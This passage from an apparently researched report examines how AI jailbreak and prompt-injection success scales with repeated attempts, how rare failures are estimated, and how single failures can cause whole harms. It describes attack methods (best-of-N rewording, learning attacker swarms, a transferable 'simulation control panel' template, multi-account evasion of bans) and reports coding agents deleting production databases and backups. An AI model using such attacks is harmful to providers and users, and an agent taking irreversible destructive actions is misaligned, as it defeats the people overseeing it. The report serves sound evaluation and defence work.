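The small gap in the second row exists because an attacker with a 1 in 100,000 chance will occasionally succeed twice, and the second success adds nothing. The gap is widest when Np is 1. Even then, the attacker's chance is 63% of the bound, so a tester who knows either number can roughly estimate the other.

System A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, shows why the cap has to apply to attempts instead of prompts. Changing the mix of prompts can't raise A's failure rate above 1%, but an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because they can discard the refusals and keep an unlucky answer. Giving extra weight to unlucky answers is therefore correct for an attacker who retries, though it is a mistake when estimating how A would do under different traffic.

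The derivation also answers the complaint that nothing determines the size of the plausible set in distributionally robust optimization. If the danger is an attacker who retries, the cap is the number of tries the attacker can make, which a tester can roughly estimate from the price of a query and the provider's limits on use. For a set of goals, the tester does the calculation for each goal separately and averages the results. That average assumes the attacker must try every goal, and an attacker who will accept whichever goal is easiest will do better than the average.

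### Why success rises slowly

In their data, Hughes and colleagues found that

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ C × N⁻ᵇ,

where C and b are positive numbers that depend on the model. Mathematicians call this kind of relationship a power law. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left-hand side is roughly the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved. Each tenfold increase in tries then divides the unbroken share by the same factor. If b is 0.3, for example, that factor is about 2.

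This is much slower than the formula for a single goal suggests. If each try at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance that every try fails is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues set out to explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They first checked individual requests in Hughes and colleagues' data and confirmed that, for each one, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries.

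The average falls slowly because goals differ. Suppose the goals' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that a goal survives N tries is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1).

After 100 tries about 1% of the goals are unbroken, and after 1,000 tries about 0.1%. Ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many goals unbroken, which is a power law with b = 1. The easy goals break almost immediately, and most of those that remain after N tries have a success probability per try below about 1/N.

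Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. If b is less than 1, this density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a large share of the goals are extremely hard. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The attack broke it on every goal within the allowed number of tries, so no very hard goals slowed the average down.

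The hard requests are partly the same for every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The shape of the curve therefore depends on both the model and the tester's choice of requests. A benchmark full of mildly improper requests will make every model seem to break after few attempts.

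### Predicting many tries from a few

Running 10,000 tries on every goal is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict ASR@N from smaller tests. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. Their predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

Feng and colleagues use fewer tries in a method they call SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. Call the parameters b and c. The share of goals that survive N tries is then approximately

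1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(b + c)/Γ(c)] × N⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. This is a power law again, and b is its exponent.

A tester who uses SABER makes n tries at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the b and c that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of the method then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only b to extend it:

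ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵇ.

For example, suppose 100 tries break 60% of the goals and b is 0.3. The prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·³, or about 80%. If b were 0.6, the prediction would be about 90%. A smaller b therefore means slower growth, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage.

Turning the formula round gives the number of tries for a target success rate τ:

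N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/b).

In the example with b at 0.3, reaching 95% would take about 102,400 tries. Supporters of the view most want this number, and Feng and colleagues include the calculation in their software.

The test of SABER covered 159 goals, with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per goal, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each goal's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method does badly because it predicts that a goal with no successes in 100 tries will never break. A goal with a true chance of 1 in 500 will show no successes in 100 tries about 82% of the time, yet 1,000 tries will break it 86% of the time.

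SABER also predicted the number of tries needed for 95% success reasonably well. It predicted 466 in one case, where the true number was 484, and 382 in another, where the true number was 320. But these predictions were based on 200 tries per goal, so even 484 was less than two and a half times the data. A tester also can't reuse the fitted b for a different combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals.

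Whether a power law is the right curve to extend is a matter of dispute. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model. They describe the unbroken share as roughly

C × N⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵐᴺ.

The number m depends on the hardest goals. If some goals have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, m is 0 and the power law remains. If the minimum success probability is some q above zero, m is −ln(1 − q) and the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. If q is 1%, fewer than one goal in 20,000 would remain unbroken after 1,000 tries.

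In their experiments, plain repetition produced a power law on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. When they added text that a search program had optimized to provoke harmful answers, the curve became closer to an exponential, because the text had made even the hardest requests more likely to succeed. The same kind of attack on a stronger model in OpenAI's GPT series still produced a power law. If they are right, a change from a power law to an exponential is a sign that, under that attack, the model can no longer reliably refuse any request.

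*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both curves. Any real test has a limited number of goals, one of which must be the hardest. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to achieve all the others, only that goal remains, and the chance that the model still resists it falls exponentially with further attempts. An exponential stage will therefore appear in any such test, even if the model would refuse some request outside the test almost indefinitely. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the prompts, the exponential stage began earlier for smaller subsets, as expected under this explanation.

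Biroli also finds that the exponent can rise with the number of tries. On one small model it rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. A fixed power law will then underestimate how many goals an attacker can break with many tries. Biroli's alternative has five parameters and assumes that the logarithms of the success probabilities roughly follow a bell curve. It used up to 100 wordings per prompt to predict the share of goals still unbroken at 10,000 wordings, and was accurate to within a factor of about 1.2 on two models. Feng and colleagues' curve was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

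These results are good evidence against relying on a fixed exponent over a hundredfold range. They don't show that Halder and colleagues' exponential is always an illusion, because Biroli tested only random variations, not text optimized against the model. Biroli also tested only small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

In Biroli's model, if two AI models are equally hard to break on a typical goal, the one whose goals vary more in difficulty is weaker against small budgets, because it has more easy goals, but stronger against large budgets, because it also has more extremely hard goals. This bears on the choice between Systems A and B.

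### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and do so accurately. To define the probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, what the attacker may do, and how the results of several attempts combine into one result per goal.

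They compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three, nobody can conclude that the new drug is better. Adding patients would not help, because the two percentages measure survival over different periods.

The published comparison of 89% with 31%, in which one jailbreak had 392 responses per goal and the other had one, makes this mistake. Let p_g be the chance of success on goal g with a single response. Leaving aside differences between the sampling settings, the two ASRs estimate

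average over goals of 1 − (1 − p_g)³⁹², and average over goals of p_g.

The single-response method produced 500 candidate prompts for each goal and used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testing 392 of those 500 would have been a fairer comparison.

They also tested how well an attacker can do without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, in its original wording, to the chat model Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and many scored below 60%. Repetition alone may therefore explain most of the apparent success of some elaborate attacks.

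Chouldechova and colleagues got the 83% using a different judge from the published study, and they point out that many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using dating apps. A temperature of 2.0 also makes outputs unusually random. But Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a more ordinary setting of 0.8. They tried 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each on Llama 2 7B, and half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the stricter of two judges.

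Nguyen and colleagues also show that the number of tries can change which attack looks better. On the older model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack had one. When each had up to five, the rewriting attack was 50 points behind. For that comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

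Extra tries help some attacks much more than others. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, one attack on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 11.9% of the time when scored on a single response and 44% over all its permitted queries. Another went only from 1.7% to 2.0%. Against the second attack, Sonnet 4 behaved like System B: it failed consistently on a few goals, and retrying didn't help the attacker with many others.

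*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating results from single and repeated trials, partly because a judge's false alarms add up over many tries. It also recommends comparing attacks either at the same budget or by the budget each needs to reach the same success rate.

Evaluators still have to decide what to count. Beyer and colleagues describe a well-known attack whose standard settings require about 256,000 model evaluations to prepare a prompt for a single final test. This is one attempt if we count final responses, but it may use more computing time than thousands of blind retries. A provider that can see only the queries reaching its service will care about the number of responses, while an attacker paying for computers will care about computing time. A useful report would give both, preferably with the cost in money.

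### Dependent attempts, learning and bans

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ assumes that attempts are independent, and critics object that real attempts are not. Hughes and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They took wordings that had worked once and sent each one another 100 times. On text, these wordings produced harmful answers about 30% of the time on average, far more often than a new random wording would, so some wordings evidently work much better than others.

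An attacker's chance of success over many attempts depends on whether they keep sending the same wording. Suppose 1% of wordings work 30% of the time and the rest never work. The average chance per attempt is 0.3%. An attacker who uses a fresh wording each time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.997^1,000). An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance, because every try fails unless that wording is among the 1% that work.

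Supporters of the measure can reply that a tester only has to copy what the attacker would do, and a sensible attacker changes the wording. The bound of Np also holds when attempts aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is at most 10%.

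The bound fails if the attacker learns from failed attempts and so improves later ones. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add another 1 in 100,000 to the next attempt's chance. The chance of succeeding within 100 attempts is then about 5%, compared with 0.1% for an attacker who learns nothing. A curve measured with blind retries would underestimate the learning attacker's chance by a factor of about 50.

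An attacker's skill makes a large difference in practice. Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with another known jailbreak and cut the tries needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It reports that a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many of these as a random search did on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

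Attackers can also automate the learning. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker out of teams of AI agents. Each agent writes a hidden instruction, sees how the target responds and tries to improve the instruction. The agents read each other's notes and best results, and can start from strategies that worked in earlier runs. The goal in each of 100 scenarios was to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task.

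The Google DeepMind researchers found that this attacker could fool even models that had seemed robust in public tests. They had turned off the protections around Google's own models, so the results describe the models and not the finished products. Every target was easier to break with a more capable attacker. The number of attempts a model can withstand may therefore fall after release as better attacking models appear, even if nobody changes the model.

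More feedback does not always produce a better attack. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive message succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, within a percentage point of the success rate of an attack that searches through many revisions. On Fable 5, the persuasive message succeeded in 0.4% of attempts. The strongest attack also differed from model to model.

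The best reply to the objection about learning is to measure different kinds of attackers separately. A developer can publish one curve for blind retries, another for an automated attacker that learns, and a third for human experts. Comparing the curves shows how much skill reduces the number of tries needed. They still don't cover an attacker who is better than all the testers, but the worst-case view has the same weakness.

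Another objection is that no attacker gets 10,000 tries, because the provider will notice and close the account. Beyer and colleagues point out that a long series of very similar requests looks suspicious and may be easy to filter. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) supports limiting attempts, but only for models that are fairly resistant to attack. Its attack broke the small model Qwen3-8B on every goal within ten attempts, so a limit of 20 or 50 would have made no difference. On OpenAI's more resistant gpt-oss models, most successes came between the 10th and the 50th attempt, and a limit of ten would have prevented them.

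A limit per account is also weaker against an attacker who has many accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the provider closes an account after 20 attempts. The attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once with one account, and an 86% chance with 100. To prevent this, the provider would have to recognize that the accounts belong to the same attacker, or make new ones hard to open.

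If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't ban attackers, who are limited only by time and computing power. Attackers can practice on such a model and then send the finished prompt to a different one. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks by small models trained for the purpose seem to carry over to other targets reasonably well. The provider of the second model would see only a handful of attempts, even if the attacker had made thousands elsewhere. A developer that relies on bans should therefore test its model with prompts that attackers have refined on other models, and measure how many get through before a ban takes effect.

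## Whether one failure does the whole harm

Each time a shop's chatbot wrongly pays a $20 refund, the shop loses another $20. Rude replies add up in the same way. But if a chatbot gives out a working recipe for a biological weapon, a second disclosure adds little harm, because the first person to get the recipe can pass it on. One failure can also do the whole harm when nobody can undo it, as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a company's records. People thinking about refunds tend to want the failure rate in expected use, while those thinking about weapons want to know whether the system can fail at all.

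### A billion queries a day

Let n be the number of queries, p the chance of failure on each one, and h the harm from each failure. If harms add up, the expected harm is

n × p × h.

If the first failure does all the harm, what matters is the chance of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the earlier formula for an attacker with N tries, except that n now counts everyone's queries together.

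As before, the result is close to n × p when failures are rare, and the two approaches then give the same answer. They separate when failures become more frequent. A service that receives a billion queries a day handles 365 billion a year, which gives these results:

| Failure rate per query | Expected failures in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 365,000 | Practically 100% |
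| 1 in a billion | 365 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.4 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 2.75 in 100 trillion | 0.01 | 1% |

Going from the first row to the second prevents 99.9% of wrong refunds. It doesn't prevent a harm that a single failure causes in full, because at least one failure is still practically certain within the year.

The last row comes from setting the chance of a failure in a year to 1% and solving for p, which gives −ln(0.99) / 365 billion, or about 3 in 100 trillion. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 109 trillion queries without a failure to show a rate that low, which is nearly 300 years of the service's traffic. A busier service needs a lower rate but also collects evidence faster, so it would still take about 300 years. A billion queries a day is a realistic assumption, since people were already sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion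 messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

The calculation is too strict in one respect, because it treats every query as a chance of catastrophe, and a request for a birthday poem won't produce a weapon recipe. Suppose only one query in a million asks for dangerous help. The service then gets 365,000 such requests a year, and the tolerable failure rate on them is about one in 36 million. Showing that the service meets this rate would take 109 million dangerous requests without a failure. A large developer might be able to run that many, but it would struggle to write that many realistic requests without near-copies.

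In principle, expected harm can cover catastrophes too. Suppose a wrong refund of $20 happens once in 1,000 queries, and a catastrophe costing $10 billion happens once in a trillion. The refunds cost an average of 2 cents per query and the catastrophe costs 1 cent, so the true total is 3 cents. But a test of a million queries will show about 1,000 wrong refunds and almost certainly no catastrophe, so the tester will report about 2 cents. The formula is correct, but the test is too small to measure how often the catastrophe happens. Some losses are also too large for anyone to absorb, even when their average cost per query is low.

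### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes a similar distinction. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do damage that retraining won't repair.

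This definition depends heavily on the retraining delay. When users of a low-stakes system start sending something new, the system may do badly for a while, but the developer retrains it on the new inputs before it does much harm. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict how the mix of inputs will change, which is the hardest part of choosing a plausible set.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a system that always does what people want, the total loss should be at most about

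ρ × k × √T,

up to a constant factor. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. Suppose a decision can cost at most $10, the delay is 1,000 decisions and the constant factor is 1. The bound is then $1 per decision after 100 million decisions and 10 cents after 10 billion. If one decision could cost $1 billion, the bound after 10 billion decisions would be $10 million per decision, which is no protection at all.

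Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for the usual training method when the loss function is convex, meaning it has a single valley. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano argues that something similar should still hold for them. He says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, but his claim is an informed guess.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety. The essay describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things get steadily worse because people can't understand what the AI is doing at each step. Average performance is the right measure there, but whoever judges the AI's actions misses the failures. A later review posted with the essay argues that existing training techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, and that abrupt, irreversible failures now matter more. The review gives no measurements,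 and its conclusion depends on people noticing the small harms.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

People assume the worst about AI systems for several reasons, and only some of these are reasons to measure the worst instance.

The argument for measuring the worst case is strongest when someone is looking for the failure, such as an attacker choosing prompts or an AI with bad goals choosing among actions that its human reviewers might approve. Even if only one option in a billion is harmful, its rarity is not reassuring, because the search selects for it.

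A pessimist may instead believe that most possibilities are bad, even when nobody is searching for the bad ones. For example, most of the models that a training run could produce might be dangerous. A training process that picks one by chance doesn't select for the worst, so the risk depends on the share of models that are dangerous. This kind of pessimism supports measuring a failure rate.

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption will also work under easier conditions. They aren't predicting that this will happen. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still study unusually bad scenarios because extra work could change the outcome in them. A buyer can't learn from either practice how often a system will fail.

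A plan may also depend on many separate things all going right, so it can be fragile even if each way it might fail sounds far-fetched.

Critics reply that worst-case assumptions often make machine learning problems impossible to solve, so a researcher who insists on them may end up with no usable system. A good worst-case result covers every mix of inputs, as defenders argue, but that doesn't help if nobody can achieve one.

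Other critics say that the distinction between a search and bad luck leaves out severity and repetition. A very rare outcome can justify great caution if it is bad enough. And if developers keep training new models, each with a small independent chance of being dangerous, they will eventually produce a dangerous one without anyone searching for it. The probability of at least one dangerous model is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is now the number of models instead of queries.

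Some security specialists object to the phrase "worst-case thinking". In their view, a careful engineer estimates how likely each failure is, taking into account people who will try to cause it. This view is probably the most useful one for a tester, because a tester can measure how much more common a failure becomes once somebody knows about it.

### When one success leads to more

The formula for at least one failure assumes that queries are independent, but people copy attacks that work. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak online. If people use it m times a day, each use succeeds with probability s, and the developer takes L days to block it, the number of failures is

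m × s × L.

If people use a prompt 10,000 times a day, it succeeds 50% of the time, and blocking it takes five days, that one prompt leads to 25,000 failures. The success rate, s, is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt found so far. Reuse therefore makes the worst prompt important even for harms that add up, such as wrong refunds.

Attacks that beat one model can also work on others, as the prompt injection competition described earlier showed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 original models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 had been the hardest for contestants to break, and the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten it worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus but worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable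 models.

One template described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single contestant wrote all 63 attacks in this group. The organizers warn that attacks may seem to transfer better than they do, because contestants could adapt a successful attack on one model to another. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. Still, a defender would be wrong to assume that each new attack threatens only one product.

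The competition also shows how much the answer depends on the kind of harm. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts on Opus. If every success does the same damage, Gemini is 17 times worse per attempt. But contestants broke Gemini in all 37 of the scored scenarios and Opus in 13. If the first success in a scenario does all the damage, the gap is less than threefold. (Gemini also faced more attempts.)

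### When every copy has the same weakness

Engineers install backups so that one broken part doesn't disable the whole system. If each of two pumps fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. But the failures aren't independent if a single flood can disable both pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and studies of nuclear plants have repeatedly found that such failures are the main reason backed-up systems are unavailable.

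The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause, and, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that the shared cause disables every component in the group. If β is 10%, both pumps fail on about

β × p = 0.1 × 0.001,

or one demand in 10,000. This is a hundred times as often as the independent calculation suggests, although each pump is as reliable as before.

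The risk handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lists the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow for causes that disable only some of the components. In the alpha-factor model, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail together. If engineers record 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, and all three pumps fail in four of them, α₃ is 4%.

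Software makes the problem worse because copies of a program contain the same bugs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to software in digital control systems. It defines a common-cause failure as one with both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which connects the components to that cause. For language models, the shared cause might be a weakness from training, and the coupling mechanism might be a web page that thousands of agents read.

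System A fails at random, so its copies fail independently and β is 0. System B's failures depend entirely on the prompt, so β is 1. Suppose a company has a second copy check the first, and the check misses a failure only if the second copy also fails on the same prompt. With A, both copies fail on one prompt in 10,000. With B, both fail on one in 100, so the check catches none of the failures.

Suppose that 10,000 agents all read the same new web page, which has a 1% chance of being dangerous to B. The expected number of failures is 100 for both systems. With A, about 100 agents fail. With B, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. B is better if a single failure does all the harm, since at least one failure is almost certain with A, but B is worse if people can cope with 100 failures and not with 10,000 at once. If an attacker can choose the page, the 1%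 no longer applies, and B should be judged by its failure rate on the worst page.

Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem. NRC guidance notes that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". The attacks that transferred from Opus suggest the same about language models, as does the clinical question that all 34 models got wrong. The competition results also show that no single β describes a pair of models. If Qwen3 VL checked Opus, it would probably miss many of the attacks that beat Opus, while Opus would resist most of the ones that beat Qwen. The standard engineering models would need changes to represent this asymmetry because, according to the NRC guidance, they assume that all components in a group are equally reliable.

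### Limiting the damage

A developer can reduce each term in m × s × L. Identity checks and limits on use lower m, the number of times people can use an attack. A filter on the model's answers lowers s, and monitoring shortens L by revealing the attack sooner. Making actions reversible lowers h, the harm from each failure. If these steps work well enough, a shared attack causes a short burst of small harms, and the average over time becomes a sensible measure again.

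Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might calculate the effect. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Theirs concerns inexperienced people who want to cause large-scale harm and who need at least two weeks of work to do it. The yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

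where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. This is n × p × h again, except that n counts serious attempts at causing harm instead of queries.

Safeguards work by making each attempt take longer. Suppose someone needs 100 forbidden answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a day per answer, the project takes 120 days. If 40% of those who try would spend 20 days but only 2% would spend 120, the safeguards prevent 95% of the successes, even though people can still get every answer if they keep trying. A shared universal jailbreak would remove nearly all of the extra 100 days, and the risk would return to its old level until the developer blocked the jailbreak.

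Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer that always responds within one month stays below it. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model, or when. That seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak might well attract more people. The researchers also say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to do great harm or the harm can follow within days.

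Some failures happen too fast for a human to stop. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes rental management software. It wiped the company's main database and all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that the cloud provider later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The restoration turned an apparently permanent loss into an expensive interruption, though the agent's action was the same. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a less fortunate case, in which an agent wiped a finished season and months of work.

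Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions, often without seeing the rest of the customer's system. The irreversible actions also include emailing a customer, which is usually much less serious than deleting a database.

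Even if few actions are irreversible, many jobs can include one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs with 100 actions would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true figure may be lower. Humans are also less often involved in complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. In its coding product, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users were still supervising the agent, and interrupted it more often than new users did, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

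### Evidence for a particular use

Whether one failure can do the whole harm depends partly on the system's job, and people can gather evidence about it before release. To judge severity, they need to estimate both the average harm from a failure and the worst harm that a single failure could do within the system's permissions. A refund agent that can pay at most $50 per customer has a known limit. If the same agent can also change the company's bank details, the refund limit is little help in estimating the worst loss.

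A company can directly test whether an action is reversible. It can delete a copy of its database, restore it from the backups and time how long this takes. It should also check that the agent can't delete the backups, and measure how quickly staff notice a problem, because an action is reversible in practice only if they notice it while it can still be undone. A 48-hour delay on deletions doesn't help if staff notice the deletion on the third day, and no delay helps after a weapon recipe has been released outside the company.

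To measure reuse, testers can rerun every successful attack on the same model, on different tasks, and on any other model used as a check. They also need to know how long the developer takes to block a published attack and how many people could use it by then. The average success rate is informative if an attack rarely works twice, but if it works half the time for anyone who pastes it in, the developer should plan for it becoming public. For the refund agent, a cap on total daily payouts would limit the loss even after the attack is public, but a cap per customer would not if the attacker can open thousands of accounts.

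## Whether rare failures can be measured with a test of feasible size

Nobody can measure a failure rate of 3 in 100 trillion, the target worked out above for a service with a billion queries a day, by running the system and counting failures. If each run fails with probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures, give or take √(Np), so the relative error of the estimate is about

1/√(Np).

Estimating a failure rate p to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that is 100 billion runs. When p is below 1/N, where N is the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate is larger than p itself, so guessing zero without testing would typically be more accurate. A test without failures still gives an upper limit on p, by the rule of three, but a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 runs can't tell whether the system fails once in a million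 runs or once in a trillion.

Researchers try to measure rare failures with tests of feasible size by making failures artificially common, extrapolating from near-failures, or calculating the failure rate from the model's internal workings.

### Making failures common

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, replaces the system with a version that fails often and then corrects for the replacement. Each output of the unsafe version counts for more or less depending on how likely the real system was to produce it. Let P(o) be the probability that the real model answers prompt x with output o, and U(o) the probability that the unsafe version does. Then

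p(x) = average over outputs o of the unsafe version of [ P(o)/U(o) × B(o) ],

where B(o) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the real model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, the unsafe version fails half the time, and every harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe version. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the real model would see no failures 95% of the time.

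Angell and colleagues built unsafe versions of the five small models they had tested with 10,000 answers per question. They compared each model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. A large multiple produces many harmful answers, but the real model would almost never give many of them, which makes the estimate noisy. The researchers therefore kept the unsafe version close to the real one, either by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by letting the real model take over after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the questions to choose the settings.

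The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting for the same accuracy, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and for made-up facts. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

The evidence is much weaker for smaller probabilities. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 answers from the real model, and left out questions for which none of those answers was harmful. Some estimates are far too small for this check to confirm. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was five in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The true probability can't be exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability.

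Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can easily be too low. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million answers and another kind once in 10,000. If the unsafe version of the model used for sampling almost never produces the more common kind, the tester will usually miss it and report a rate of about one in a million, which is about a hundred times too low.

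The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They suggest extending it to conversations with a simulated user. A conversation's weight would then be the product of the weights of its turns, so small mismatches between the two versions would multiply. If the ratio is off by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000, and a single run can dominate the estimate. Agents with long trajectories will probably be much harder to test this way than chatbots.

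An accurate p(x) is most useful to a tester who counts an attacker's attempts, because the tester can use it to calculate the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once in any number of tries at prompt x. But the tester learns nothing about other prompts, including rewordings of x.

Earlier researchers studied failures that are rare because few inputs cause them. Jones and colleagues name Uesato and colleagues' 2018 paper on autonomous driving and Webb and colleagues' work on image networks among the forerunners of their own work. Webb and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches a failure in stages. A tester might start with 1,000 random inputs, keep the 100 that come closest to failing, replace the other 900 with slightly altered copies of those 100, and repeat. If it takes nine rounds to reach inputs that fail, the failure rate is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion,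 and the tester has run thousands of inputs instead of billions. The method works only if the tester can tell how close an input came to failing.

### Forecasting from near-failures

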